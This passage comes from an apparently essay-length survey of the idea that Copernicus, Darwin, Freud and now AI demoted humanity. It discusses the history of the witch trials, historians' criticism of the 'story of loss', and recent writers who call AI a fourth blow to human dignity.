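Francis Bacon complained in 1623 that the search for final causes, or purposes, is barren, like a virgin consecrated to God. Someone who knows what causes a thing can sometimes produce or prevent it, rather than just admire its purpose. But Bacon overstated his case. William Harvey, who published his discovery of the circulation of the blood in 1628, told the chemist Robert Boyle that he got the idea by asking what the valves in the veins were for. Still, knowing causes has usually given people more control than knowing purposes.

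Anaesthesia in childbirth shows how a new power can displace the meaning people gave to pain. In Genesis, God tells Eve that she will bring forth children in sorrow, so some Christians understood labour pains as a punishment. In November 1847 the Edinburgh physician James Young Simpson introduced chloroform for women in labour, and within weeks he published a reply to religious objections. He argued that the Hebrew word translated as "sorrow" meant effort rather than pain, and pointed out that God had put Adam into a deep sleep before removing his rib. Queen Victoria took chloroform in 1853. The historian A. D. Farr later looked for evidence that the clergy had resisted and found little.

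People seem to have given up the belief easily once they had a remedy. If the belief had kept women in pain, people should have had to give it up first. This fits Svozil's account, in which better material conditions helped produce more liberal attitudes. It also means that the gain depends on who controls the remedy, because the advances that made surgery safer for willing patients also made it easier to sterilize unwilling ones.

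### From a given dignity to an earned one

Stoffel (2022), in *A Persistent Myth*, reconstructs how optimists have described this change. In their version, the Ancients had a positional dignity, which they passively received from the place someone else had assigned them in the cosmos. The Moderns lost that place through their own efforts, because seeing through appearances took courage and intelligence. In the process, they discovered that their real dignity lay in those abilities, an intellectual dignity that they had earned.

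The optimists also thought that this demotion was necessary for science because it cured people of two prejudices that had supported the old astronomy: excessive trust in the senses and constant explanation by purposes, which Stoffel calls "finalistic reasoning". The humiliation even became a source of pride, since only a strong character could accept it.

Stoffel does not endorse this story, and he thinks it misdescribes the old cosmos. He suggests that it has lasted because it flatters the people who tell it, who condemn the Ancients for vanity while taking at least as much pride in their own intelligence.

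Even if the exchange happened as the optimists describe, the two kinds of dignity don't belong to the same people. An infant or an illiterate peasant had a place in the medieval order simply by being human. Very few people have discovered anything about the planets. The rest can share in intellectual dignity only indirectly, perhaps as members of the species that produced Newton or, like Weber's streetcar passenger, by believing that they could find things out. A more intelligent machine could also threaten this intellectual dignity.

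Bertrand Russell's essay "A Free Man's Worship" (1903) is the best-known statement of what an individual might gain. Russell accepted the bleakest version of the scientific picture, in which humans arose unplanned and everything they achieve will end in the ruins of the solar system. He thought people now had to build their lives on "the firm foundation of unyielding despair". But he distinguished power from goodness. Earlier worshippers, he argued, had bowed to whatever made the world because it was powerful. Someone who sees that the world comes from blind forces owes it no reverence and can judge it by his own ideals. He is free "to examine, to criticise, to know", even though nature will kill him.

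This answers the view that the loss left nothing behind, since a believer who thinks that God arranged the world for the best cannot easily condemn the arrangement. But it is an inner freedom, which even a prisoner could have. Russell's argument also relied on his belief in 1903 that good and evil are objective, so that his free man finds his ideals rather than inventing them. In the preface to *Mysticism and Logic* (1917), he wrote that he had become less convinced of this objectivity. Without it, the free man who condemns the universe is only reporting that he dislikes it, and he again faces what Weber described, a conflict between values that science cannot settle.

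The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg defended the modern attitude without relying on objective values of this kind. In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966), he opposed Karl Löwith, who had argued that the modern belief in progress was the Christian story of salvation with God removed. If Löwith was right, modern people had borrowed ideas they had no right to. Blumenberg replied that they had found their own answer to a problem Christian theologians had created.

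In Blumenberg's account, the problem came from late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham, who insisted that nothing limits God's will. God could have made any world he liked, and did not have to make one that suited human beings or that they could understand. This left people without an order they could rely on. They responded with what Blumenberg called self-assertion, which means deciding for themselves how to deal with a reality that is not arranged for their benefit. They tested hypotheses and built instruments because they could no longer assume that the world would meet their needs. They also stopped following Augustine's teaching that curiosity is a vice.

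Self-assertion involves no claim to the authority of a discovered purpose, so Weber's mockery of intellectuals who pick a faith does not apply to it. But Blumenberg dates the loss of order to before 1543. If he is right, the loss did make people freer, but Copernicus and Galileo were among those it freed, and their discoveries did not cause the loss.

### Why the witch trials ended

The end of the European witch trials is a better test of whether science made people freer, because the trials involved many ordinary people and historians can count the cases. Leeson and Russ (2017), in *Witch Trials*, report the consensus that courts tried between 100,000 and 110,000 people from about 1400 to 1750 and executed about half of them. Their own records cover 43,240 of the accused in 21 countries. Prosecutions rose steeply from about 1555, and about 60 per cent of them took place between 1560 and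 1630. They dropped sharply around 1650 and by about 1700 had returned to their pre-1555 level. England executed its last witch in 1685 and repealed its Witchcraft Act in 1736.

The witch-craze collapsed during Newton's lifetime, so science is a plausible cause. *Balthasar Bekker and the Decline of the Witch-Craze* (Attfield, 1984) discusses the historian Keith Thomas's explanation for England. According to Thomas, educated people came to assume that nature is orderly and that events they could not yet explain would turn out to have natural causes. Someone who believes this will not blame a neighbour's curse when his cow dies.

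Balthasar Bekker, a Dutch Calvinist minister, made the connection between disenchantment and freedom explicit in *The Enchanted World* (1690), which sold four thousand copies in two months. He took from Descartes the principle that a spirit cannot move matter without a body. The devil is a spirit, so unless he has a body he cannot raise storms, possess people or make pacts with them, and Bekker concluded that nobody need fear him. He dared the devil to prove his power at sea, and his ship came through undamaged. His church dismissed him, but Attfield shows that his book provoked controversy all over Germany, where courts were still burning witches.

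This explanation fits the earlier dates poorly. The worst decades of witch trials came after Copernicus, while Kepler and Galileo were working. A court in Württemberg tried Kepler's mother for witchcraft, and he helped win her release in 1621 by attacking the evidence, without denying that witches exist. The Dutch had stopped burning witches long before Bekker wrote. In England, Reginald Scot denied in 1584 that anyone could make a pact with the devil, and he drew on Neoplatonism, a philosophy that held there were hidden sympathies between things, rather than on mechanics.

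Scientists did not agree about witches either. Robert Boyle and Joseph Glanvill, both fellows of the Royal Society, England's leading scientific body, defended the reality of spirits. According to *The Decline of Magic* in Reviews in History, a review of a book by the historian Michael Hunter, other fellows were sceptical and the Society avoided the subject. Later writers, such as the scholar Richard Bentley, still credited the Society with the decline of belief in witches: "No thanks to Atheists, but to the Royal Society and College of Physicians". In Hunter's account, the scepticism came from the wits of the London coffee houses, and respectable clergymen adopted it afterwards. The reviewer adds that nobody really disproved witchcraft, and that educated people dropped it partly because it had become something only the ignorant believed.

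Judges had their own reasons to end witch trials. Johnson and Koyama (2014), in *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France*, point out that a court could hardly convict anyone of witchcraft under the ordinary rules of evidence. Jean Bodin, a French jurist who wanted more convictions, admitted that under regular procedure not one witch in a million would be punished. Local judges therefore relaxed the rules and used torture or the testimony of small children. The Parlement of Paris, the highest court in France, kept to them, and upheld 74 of the 249 death sentences that reached it before 1600 and fewer than 5 per cent of those between 1611 and 1640.

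A higher court could enforce its standards of proof only if local judges had to obey it, so the argument about proof also depends on the power of the state. In 1670 an apprentice weaver named Bacqué toured about thirty villages in south-western France and identified 6,210 people as witches as the inhabitants filed past him. Local magistrates began proceedings. The king's minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert had Bacqué sent to the Bastille and annulled the prosecutions, on the ground that they would cause disorder and violate the rules of justice. More generally, Johnson and Koyama found that courts held about half as many witch trials where the French crown collected one standard deviation more tax per head.

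Leeson and Russ propose a different cause. After the Reformation, Catholic and Protestant clergy competed for followers, and they prosecuted witches to advertise that their own church could protect people from the devil. The Peace of Westphalia of 1648 fixed the religion of most German territories, so the clergy had much less to gain by advertising. Leeson and Russ measured competition by the number of battles in Europe's religious wars, 424 in all. Each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8 per cent more people on trial, or about 3 per cent after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes common to all of them. Bad weather, a popular rival explanation, had no statistically significant effect.

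The theory fits the timing of the trials well, especially their decline around 1650. But battles are a crude measure of competition. The Netherlands had 54 battles and tried 369 people, whereas Switzerland had 4 and tried 9,796. The New York Review of Books has also described Hugh Trevor-Roper's older theory, which traced the trials to the religious wars, as too reductive.

A change in belief may still have contributed to the decline in trials. Johnson and Koyama argue against this, noting that the English jurist William Blackstone still affirmed the existence of witchcraft in the 1760s. But in their estimates, trials throughout France fell to roughly a third of their earlier level after 1609, and to a quarter after 1650, for reasons that tax revenue does not explain. They allow that fading belief may explain part of this. The decline in trials could also have weakened belief. News of confessions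 and burnings had spread the fear of witches from one village to the next, so when courts stopped producing confessions, people had less reason to believe.

Science therefore did less to end the witch trials than the liberating view requires. Judges who still believed in witches saved many of the accused by insisting on proof, and they were doing so in Paris before Galileo built a telescope. It is more plausible that science made the change permanent. After the Parlement of Paris overturned a sentence, better evidence could still have convicted the next woman. The British act of 1736 ruled this out by abolishing the crime of witchcraft and making it an offence to pretend to have magical powers. Parliament could hardly have passed such a law while most of its members believed in those powers, but by then no English court had executed a witch for fifty years.

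## Historians who reject the story of loss

Several historians think that much of what the story of loss describes never happened. Some argue that Copernicus raised the Earth's standing, and others that belief in magic never went away. People who mourn the old cosmos and people who are glad to be rid of it mostly agree on the story these historians reject, in which Copernicus moved the Earth out of a place of honour and later scientists drove spirits and magic out of nature.

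### The bottom of the universe

The Canadian historian of ideas Dennis Danielson has done more than most to correct the claim that Copernicus dethroned the Earth. Danielson (2001), in *The Great Copernican Cliché*, complained that almost all school science textbooks repeat it. In his view, they confuse a theory about where the Earth is with a belief about how much humans matter. Aristotle had put the Earth at the centre because he thought earth was the heaviest element and heavy things sank there, so the position was not an honour. Danielson, in *The Bones of Copernicus*, quotes writers who found the location disgusting. In 1486 the Italian philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola wrote of the "excrementary and filthy parts of the lower world", and the French essayist Michel de Montaigne thought that humans lived in "the worst and deadest part of the universe".

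Stoffel explains why the middle of a sphere came to be called its bottom. People who believed in a flat Earth had called the sky the top and the ground the bottom. When astronomers replaced the flat world with a sphere, the sky remained the top, so the bottom had to be the place farthest from every part of the sky, which is the centre. Nothing could be lower than this new bottom, since every direction from the centre leads up, whereas there might always be something lower under a flat Earth.

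Danielson's quotations prove a little less than he suggests. Pico's phrase comes from his *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, in which God also tells Adam that he was put in the middle of the world so that he could look around more easily. Montaigne goes on to mock man for imagining himself above the Moon while he lives in the mud. Both writers thought the Earth was a low place, but Pico admired the people who lived there, while Montaigne thought they were too proud. Stoffel points out that medieval thinkers ranked humans above the stars and only slightly below spiritual beings. If humans could rank that high while living in a low place, moving the Earth need not have changed their rank.

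### The Earth among the stars

Some early critics of Copernicus worried about the Sun instead. Giovanni Maria Tolosani, a Dominican friar, complained that Copernicus had put an indestructible body in a place subject to destruction. In his book, Copernicus had defended the new position by comparing the Sun to a lamp in a beautiful temple and asking where else anyone would put it to light everything at once. He did not think he was humbling humanity, and he wrote in his preface to the Pope that God had made the world for our sake.

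Danielson and Graney (2026), in *A Universe of Earths*, describe the older universe as a house with two storeys and argue that Copernicus moved the Earth upstairs. Galileo was delighted. In the *Starry Messenger* (1610) he announced that the Earth takes part in "the dance of the stars", outshines the Moon, and is not "the sump where the universe's filth and ephemera collect". Kepler praised the moving Earth for its view, as Pico had praised the stationary one. He thought that astronomers had gained the best possible observatory, with Mars, Jupiter and Saturn above them and Venus, Mercury and the Sun below, on a ship that carried them round once a year to take their measurements.

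Stoffel doubts that everyone around 1600 thought Copernicus had promoted the Earth. People who still saw the centre of the universe as the bottom would have wondered why the humble Earth deserved to rise and the Sun to fall. But many Copernicans, Kepler above all, saw the centre as the source of light and motion. By that standard the Earth had lost the best position, though they could take comfort in seeing the Sun there. Galileo knew both views and used the older one to make the old astronomy look bad. Stoffel thinks Danielson's side has paid too little attention to how these views overlapped, so it would also be too simple to say that Copernicus just raised the Earth.

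### A humiliation with a happy narrator

Danielson traces the earliest complaints about human vanity that mention Copernicus to France, more than a century after the astronomer's death. In Cyrano de Bergerac's comic novel *The Other World*, published in 1657, a traveller lands in Canada and explains the new astronomy to its governor. In the passage that Bewildering Stories translates as *The World Does So Turn*, he says that nature puts the Sun in the middle of the universe for the same reason that it puts seeds in the middle of an apple. He adds that it would be as silly for the Sun to circle the Earth as for a fireplace to revolve around a roasting skylark. Cyrano regards the centre as the best place, and he blames the older astronomy on the "insupportable arrogance of Mankind".

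Fontenelle popularized the charge in *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds* (1686), in which a narrator explains the planets to a Marchioness. The narrator compares humanity to a mad Athenian who believed that every ship entering the port of Piraeus belonged to him, and says that Copernicus did well to humble people who claimed the best place in the universe. The Marchioness asks what vanity can have to do with astronomy and tells him, "I esteem myself just as highly as I did before." He replies that a philosopher wants the best place in the universe for his planet just as a man of the world wants the most honourable place in a room.

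This comparison contains the mistake that Stoffel thinks produced the story of loss. The middle of a room is usually the place of honour, and by Fontenelle's time the Sun occupied the middle of the universe. Readers therefore assumed that people had always valued the centre, forgetting that it had once been considered the bottom of the universe. In 1810 Goethe wrote that Copernicus had forced the Earth to give up a "colossal privilege". Stoffel dates the settled modern version of the story to between 1835 and 1925, when positivists, Darwinians and Freudians all had uses for it.

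In *The Copernican myths*, Singham (2007) suggests that opponents of Copernicus may have introduced the idea of demotion to turn ordinary believers against him by appealing to their pride. This is plausible as propaganda but fits the known texts badly, because Cyrano and Fontenelle both supported Copernicus. Fontenelle's narrator even says he takes pleasure in seeing the Earth mixing in the crowd of planets.

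### What the moving Earth did cost

Stoffel doesn't think the story is simply false. He grants that people who told it later really did feel humiliated. He also argues that both sides have overlooked a privilege the Earth had in the old astronomy, that of standing still. The Earth might be the lowest place, but the perfect and blessed bodies of the heavens travelled round it and supplied its needs, which many people took as confirmation that the cosmos existed for them. According to Stoffel, both supporters and opponents of Copernicus judged the worth of humans more by the Earth's rest than by its central position. Fontenelle was wrong about the centre, but he was right that the Earth had lost its servants. His narrator jokes that Copernicus set the Earth to work as a punishment for its "indolent repose", and that of all its heavenly attendants only the Moon stayed.

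Soon after Galileo's first telescopic discoveries, John Donne wrote in *An Anatomy of the World* (1611) that the "new philosophy calls all in doubt" and that the world was "all in pieces, all coherence gone". The poem is an elegy for a patron's young daughter, and it lists the new astronomy among many signs that the world is decaying. Donne does not say that humans have lost an exalted place. In *Ignatius His Conclave*, a satire he published the same year, Copernicus boasts to Lucifer that he raised both Lucifer and his prison, the Earth, into the heavens. So Donne knew that Copernicus could be said to have promoted the Earth, and still found the new astronomy disturbing. He mourned the loss of order, which is closer to what Koyré described.

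Singham quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn on the difficulties facing Christians who took Copernicus seriously. If the Earth is one planet among several, the others may have inhabitants, who can't be descended from Adam and may never have heard of Christ. Fontenelle anticipated this objection in his preface and replied that inhabitants of the Moon need not be human. His reply protected the doctrine of original sin but gave humans possible rivals, since, as Sumberg notes, he allowed that beings on other worlds might be superior to humans and have a sixth sense. Another of Kuhn's difficulties comes from moving the Earth up into the heavens. If a sinful planet belongs there, the heavens are no longer a pure place to which a sinner can hope to escape. Kuhn adds that sixteenth-century writers rarely spelled these problems out, which may be why Copernicus's first readers seem so calm.

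Pascal was frightened by the size of the universe, so Danielson's evidence about the centre does not apply to his fear. Copernicus had to assume that the universe was about a billion times larger in volume than previously thought, because the stars did not appear to shift as the Earth moved. Kepler's answer to worries about size, which Danielson quotes with approval, is a good one for people who believe in souls. Kepler called human beings fine bits of dust, but thought that none of them would give up their soul for a body as wide as the universe.

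### The persistence of magic

The American scholar of religion Jason Josephson-Storm attacked the other half of the story in *The Myth of Disenchantment* (2017), which he summarized in The New Atlantis. Many theorists have defined modern people as those who no longer believe in spirits, myth or magic, but he cites surveys in which most people in Europe and North America do, to varying degrees. In a 2005 Gallup poll, for example, 73 per cent of Americans held at least one of ten paranormal beliefs, though no single belief had majority support. About 37 per cent believed in haunted houses and 21 per cent in witches. Josephson-Storm adds that belief in ghosts and magic often rises where Christianity declines, so a society can undergo secularization (the decline of religious belief, practice or authority) without becoming disenchanted.

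Josephson-Storm found magical beliefs among the people who supposedly ended them. Francis Bacon wanted the word magic "restored to its ancient and honorable meaning", and Newton spent years on alchemy and on hidden codes in the Bible. Two centuries later, séances and secret magical societies were in fashion, and Josephson-Storm used the letters and diaries of the scholars who announced that magic had disappeared to show that many of them took an interest. Freud was curious about telepathy, and Weber knew the mystics who gathered at Monte Verità, a colony in the Swiss Alps.

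People were saying that magic was vanishing long before the scientific revolution. In *The Canterbury Tales*, written more than two hundred years before Galileo used a telescope, Geoffrey Chaucer's Wife of Bath says that Britain was once full of fairies but that nobody sees elves any more. Spellbook writers had long claimed to be recovering lost arts, since a spell is more attractive if hardly anyone has it. Josephson-Storm concludes that people who believe in magic have always said that it is vanishing.

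Weber's defenders can reply that he defined disenchantment by calculability, not by how many people believe in spirits. Marie and Pierre Curie attended séances, and Marie came to believe that a medium had real powers. But the critic Alan Jacobs argues that these séances were not enchanted, because the Curies held them under laboratory conditions. They treated the medium's powers as testable, as Weber would have expected of disenchanted people.

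The reply works for the Curies, but not for everyone. A woman who pays a healer to lift a curse is doing what Weber thought modern people no longer needed to do, and if millions do it, he was wrong about those millions. His claim is more plausible as a description of institutions. An insurance company handling a claim for a burnt house doesn't investigate whether a neighbour cursed it, even if half the staff read their horoscopes. Josephson-Storm accepts something close to this, since he agrees that people have pushed magic out of certain sectors of society. The end of the witch trials was a change of this kind, and it made a great difference to the accused even if their neighbours still believed in witchcraft.

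### Subtraction stories

Josephson-Storm counts Charles Taylor among the theorists he has refuted, because Taylor says that people five hundred years ago lived in an enchanted world and that we do not. But Taylor also disputes the usual history. In *A Secular Age* (2007) he criticizes what he calls subtraction stories, which explain modernity by saying that people have "lost, or sloughed off, or liberated themselves from" earlier illusions. People who tell these stories assume that modern values were there all along, hidden under superstition, and appeared once science had cleared it away.

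Taylor thinks that people had to create those values. This is plausible because the ancient followers of Epicurus had already rejected divine providence, and they wanted a quiet life among friends. They did not conclude that everyone has equal rights or that they should relieve the suffering of distant strangers. Modern humanists believe both, and in Taylor's account they came to do so largely by adapting Christian charity and Christian projects of moral reform to worldly ends. This counts against the view that discoveries liberated people just by destroying old beliefs. Poullain, for example, also needed a principle of equal opportunity.

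Doug Sikkema, reviewing Josephson-Storm's book in The New Atlantis, uses Taylor's idea against it. He argues that Josephson-Storm also treats disenchantment as a subtraction, the removal of certain beliefs, and then shows that people never gave them up. Taylor, a practising Catholic, accepts that modern people believe in unseen beings, but claims that they now do so in a society that treats disenchantment as the normal assumption. Josephson-Storm lists twenty-two thinkers, among them Spinoza and William James, who thought that matter was in some way alive or aware, and calls this view a "counter-current". Sikkema replies that the term implies a main current for the view to run against.

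Another reader, John Wilson, asked what evidence could persuade Sikkema that Taylor was wrong. The question is fair, because no survey could refute a defence that treats every surviving believer as an exception. But better evidence about the past could count against Taylor. If historians found that many sixteenth-century villagers also regarded spirits as doubtful, or as something one might choose to believe in, the contrast between their world and ours would shrink.

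The Australian historian Peter Harrison argues in *The Bible, Protestantism, and the Rise of Natural Science* (1998) that Protestants removed many of nature's meanings by changing how they read scripture. Medieval readers thought that the words of the Bible referred to things, and that those things stood for spiritual truths, so a pelican could stand for Christ. Protestant reformers insisted on the literal sense, in which a pelican was only a bird, and naturalists had to look for some other order among the animals. If Harrison is right, the loss of meaning helped to produce the new science instead of resulting from it. His explanation can't be complete, because Galileo and Descartes were Catholics, but it fits Taylor's view that religious reformers began disenchantment.

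In *The Territories of Science and Religion* (2015), Harrison also objects to the idea that science took ground from religion over the centuries. For Thomas Aquinas, *scientia* and *religio* were primarily virtues, the first a trained habit of reasoning and the second an inner devotion to God. The words came to mean rival bodies of doctrine much later. Harrison says that a historian who describes a long war between science and religion is like one who claims to have discovered a war between Israel and Egypt in 1600. Conflicts such as Galileo's trial did occur, but the people involved did not see themselves as fighting for science or for religion.

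### Darwin, Freud and what is left

Danielson's correction does not apply to Darwin. Medieval thinkers had given humans a high rank because of their souls, and Kepler was untroubled by the size of the universe for the same reason. Darwin's account of the mind threatened that rank directly, and people objected at once. In November 1859, the month the *Origin* appeared, Darwin's old geology teacher Adam Sedgwick wrote to him that breaking the link between the material and the moral would "sink the human race into a lower grade of degradation". This sense of loss did not depend on misremembering how people had previously viewed humanity. Darwin offered a more cheerful reading at the end of *The Descent of Man*, where he excused people for taking some pride in having risen to the top of the organic scale.

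Freud put the cases of Copernicus and Darwin together in 1917 and added a third, his own discovery that people are not masters of their own minds. He was trying to explain why so many people resisted psychoanalysis. The series ranked him with two scientists who had turned out to be right, and if their theories had wounded human pride, his critics' disagreement could be put down to wounded pride too.

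Danielson (2009), in a chapter of the collection *Galileo Goes to Jail*, suspects a similar motive in everyone who has enjoyed the story since Fontenelle. They say that science has made humanity less important, while presenting themselves as the enlightened few who can bear to hear it. This supports Stoffel's suggestion that the story lasted because it flatters those who tell it. The feeling of demotion can still be sincere. Stephen Hawking and George Ellis wrote in 1973 that humans had been "steadily demoted" since Copernicus, and many people who grew up hearing this do feel small under the night sky. But they learned the feeling from a story about the discovery, and the people who made or first accepted the discovery seldom describe feeling this way.

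If the critics are right, Darwin is the only clear case of a demotion that people felt at the time, and one case is weak evidence of a pattern. Koyré's account of loss still holds, and Danielson's evidence strengthens it, because once the Earth could join the heavens, the universe no longer had a higher and a lower part. But the early Copernicans did not feel that the new astronomy diminished their dignity. The first writers known to have called the change humbling did so more than a century later, and they were pleased about it. Whether Copernicus had raised or lowered the Earth depended on how people valued the centre. A writer who uses him to predict how people will feel about intelligent machines would likewise need to know how they value their own intelligence.

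## The view that AI is the next discovery of the same kind

Since at least 1993, writers have proposed adding a fourth blow to Freud's three, and the blow they propose is usually the computer. They disagree about what people lose this time.

### From three blows to a fourth

Freud (1917) argued in *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis* that the first blow took away people's belief that the Earth's central position was a sign that it dominated the universe. Danielson and other historians reject this account of the old cosmos. The second blow, in his view, came from Darwin, who ended the separation people had made between themselves and animals by denying that animals could reason and claiming an immortal soul for themselves. The third was Freud's own claim that people are unaware of much of what happens in their minds.

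Freud called the third blow, psychoanalysis, the most painful, because people humbled by astronomy and biology could still feel in control of their own minds. He admitted that philosophers such as Schopenhauer had described the unconscious before him, but he thought psychoanalysts met more hostility because their evidence touched "every individual personally". By that standard, AI should hurt a good deal, since far more people have used it than have ever undergone psychoanalysis.

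The American historian Bruce Mazlish proposed a fourth blow in his 1993 book *The Fourth Discontinuity*. A discontinuity is a supposed break between humans and something else, in this case machines. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Fourth Discontinuity*, Mazlish thought that people differ from machines only in degree and would soon stop seeing themselves as separate from them. Explaining the Future's *Fourth Discontinuity* divides his claim into two parts: that people can no longer realistically think of humans without machines, and that the same concepts now explain how both work. The first part was arguably true of farmers with ploughs. The second challenges human pride more, but two things can share a description and still differ in important ways, as a living heart and a mechanical pump do.

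The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi (2008), in *Artificial intelligence's new frontier*, gave the fourth place to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science. He thinks people are starting to see themselves as "inforgs", informational organisms that share an environment with "clever, engineered artefacts" and are not dramatically different from them. In a 2014 letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that humans have lost their place at the centre of the world of information. Elsewhere he adds that digital technology threatens human freedom by making people's choices easier to predict and manipulate. People can feel this loss without clever machines. A woman may feel less free when she learns that a shop's simple software predicted what she would buy before she had decided.

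Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, call AI a fourth decentering. They think it removes humans from "the apex of intelligence", whether or not machines are conscious. Earlier researchers had tried to make machines reason by the rules of logic, so people could still say that intuition was uniquely human. Cambria and colleagues think neural networks have now reproduced intuition too. Their example is a choice that logic cannot settle, between a world where all cats are female and all dogs are male and a world where the reverse is true. They say that most men in Western culture find the first more plausible, because their brains represent "dog" with a pattern of activity more like the one for "man" than the one for "woman". Artificial networks also represent meanings as patterns that can be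 more or less alike, so they can draw the same kind of analogy.

These writers put three different losses in the same place on the list. Someone could agree with Mazlish that people and machines work alike and still think that people are much cleverer. The loss of freedom that Floridi describes requires only that machines predict people well. Only the loss that Cambria and colleagues describe requires machines to think as well as people or better.

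### Caring about human thought without ranking it first

Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and the mathematician Terence Tao make the most careful version of the comparison with Copernicus in their March 2026 paper, *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*. They imagine a future in which AI matches or exceeds human experts in every practical respect, and ask how people should then think about their own intellectual work. They first reject three answers.

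One answer is to stop asking what the work is for. Mathematicians can treat their subject as the manipulation of symbols according to rules, physicists can "shut up and calculate", and artists can make whatever a client orders. If only the technical specification matters, it makes no difference whether a human or a machine meets it. Klowden and Tao object that this view leaves out much of what people in these fields do. A professor who holds it has little to tell a student who asks why she should study mathematics or which problems are worth her time.

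People can also insist that human thought has a special quality that no machine could have, however well it performs. Klowden and Tao suspect a double standard. Humans also sometimes succeed through luck, rote memory and loose association, but when AI systems do the same, critics take it as proof that they understand nothing. The position also gets weaker over time, because its defenders rely on a shrinking list of things that machines can't do. Klowden and Tao compare this to the "god of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever scientists have not yet explained. A theologian writing in Worldcrunch adds that the special quality may stop mattering in practice. Someone who is terrified of dying may not mind whether an AI assistant is really intelligent if its advice feels caring.

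Some AI enthusiasts believe instead that machines will soon surpass every human ability, so there is no point in discussing what human thought is worth. The most extreme of them see thinking as a chore to hand over as quickly as possible. Klowden and Tao reply that people who did this might lose the ability to monitor, control or even understand the machines that ran their civilization. This is a good reason for people to keep thinking, but it would no longer apply if the machines proved trustworthy, so it doesn't show that human thought is valuable for its own sake.

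They find a more promising precedent in chess. No grandmaster has been able to beat the best programs for decades, but people still play. Players train with the programs, use them to re-examine old openings, and have invented competitions that allow different amounts of machine help. They still ask what the game is and why it is worth playing, and none of the three rejected positions describes their answers.

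Klowden and Tao propose that people treat their intelligence as they now treat the Earth. Astronomers accept that the Earth has no special status under the laws of nature. People can still put its problems first, while recognising that other planets would matter just as much to any inhabitants. Similarly, people can accept that human and artificial intelligence belong to one category, with many differences between them, and stop arguing about which is at the centre. They can still care most about human thought because it is theirs. An outside perspective might also help them understand it better, though it is unclear how far AI can provide one, since current models learn largely from what humans have produced.

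Klowden and Tao's argument withstands the historians' criticism better than Freud's list does, because it requires only that people thought the Earth different in kind from the heavens, as Aristotle's followers did. The centre of the old cosmos need not have been a place of honour. The argument also distinguishes ranking something highest from caring about it most. A Welsh poet, for example, can love Welsh above all other languages without believing it is the best.

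But AI, unlike other planets, may do work that people now do. If a machine makes better diagnoses than a doctor does, she can go on caring about her own, but her patients may not. People can take the Copernican attitude toward their own thinking, but this doesn't ensure that anyone else will need that thinking.

When Klowden and Tao wrote, they thought that no AI could yet resolve deep mathematical conjectures entirely on its own. They warned that new advances might make their remarks outdated, and this claim was out of date within months. Their main argument does not depend on the claim, because they designed it for a future in which machines match human experts.

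### What people might gain

Cambria and colleagues expect people to adapt to AI because societies eventually absorbed the ideas of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, often after fierce resistance. They write that "dignity need not be grounded in cognitive supremacy," and think people will stop measuring their worth by how well they perform and will care more about wisdom, empathy and ethical responsibility.

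Cambria and colleagues choose replacements that have a weakness, because they also ask readers to imagine AI that outperforms humans in every cognitive domain, including ethical deliberation. People who based their dignity on being better at ethics than machines would then need another basis for it, and Cambria and colleagues themselves describe the capacities they recommend as uniquely human only "for the time being". They do better with an ideal they take from Freud, which is to interpret oneself honestly, respond to other people and live without flattering illusions. People can live like this without outdoing machines, just as they can be brave without being braver than everyone else.

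In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, Benjamin Bratton, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, calls AI a "Copernican Trauma in the making" and sorts people's reactions to it into the five stages of grief that the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described in 1969. People in denial say that AI is only statistics. Angry people defend a human spark against it, and bargainers hope to tame it through policy and alignment with human values. Those in the depressed stage expect catastrophe, while those who have reached acceptance are relieved to think it was all inevitable. Bratton finds some insight and some self-deception in each stage. He thinks these people have lost the belief that intelligence is what it feels like from the inside and belongs to humans alone.

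He does not grieve for it himself. In his account, intelligence began evolving long before humans appeared, and it exists in shared structures such as language as well as in individual brains. He sees no reason to think that its history ends with one species of primate, and he calls this "the happiest news possible".

This will appeal to people who value intelligence wherever it occurs, but someone who cares mainly about her grandchildren will probably first want to know what would happen to them. Bratton's diagnosis has the same defect as Freud's remarks about wounded pride, since it suggests why people might object to AI without showing that their objections are mistaken. A model may be dangerous even if the official who wants to test it before its release is bargaining with the future.

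*AI as Liberation*, an essay in the American religious magazine First Things, describes the gain that comes closest to an old-fashioned liberation. It starts from the British sociologist Michael Young, who introduced the word "meritocracy" in 1958 as a criticism. The children of successful people now judge themselves by their achievements, and anything less than Harvard or a corner office feels like a disaster. The essay describes a young doctor who bases her sense of herself on her degree, then sees software diagnose a scan in the time it takes her to put on her coat. She loses prestige, but she may discover that she matters because God created her in his image. The essay draws on the Israeli computer scientist Moshe Koppel, who argues that religion consists of commitments people keep even when they don't feel like it, and that it deliberately offers goods outside the market. One such commitment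 is attending synagogue, which a machine can't do for someone even if it can do his job.

This prediction reverses the historical pattern. Stoffel's optimists said people had exchanged a dignity they received for one they earned. The essayist expects them to lose the earned dignity and take back the received one. Weber would probably have objected that someone who turns to God because software has ruined her career is choosing a faith to get what believers have. Koppel's point about commitment partly answers this objection, because a woman who has kept the Sabbath every week for twenty years has more than a private substitute for religion, whatever her reasons were for starting.

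### How AI could change what people value

All these predictions assume that people will change their values when they learn what machines can do. But a machine's ability to prove theorems does not by itself imply how anyone should live, just as the motion of the Earth did not.

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, describe six ways in which technology can change people's beliefs about what is good or right. They take no position on whether the moral truth changes as well. Technology can give people new options. Once mechanical ventilators could keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, doctors had to decide whether they could use them to preserve organs for transplant, and this led to a new definition of death. Technology can also change how risky or difficult something is, as effective contraception did for sex outside marriage, which then lost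 much of its stigma. It can make new relationships possible, perhaps with robots, and it can change what people expect of each other. For example, people with mobile phones are now expected to explain why they didn't answer a call. Technology can also shift power between people. American car salespeople became more honest once customers could compare prices online and escape a hard sell by hanging up the phone.

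None of these five mechanisms requires people to think differently about the place of humans in the world. Contraception changed sexual morality without making people think humans were less special. AI could change values in the same way, for instance by making companionship or expert advice very cheap, and the comparison with Copernicus would then explain little of the change.

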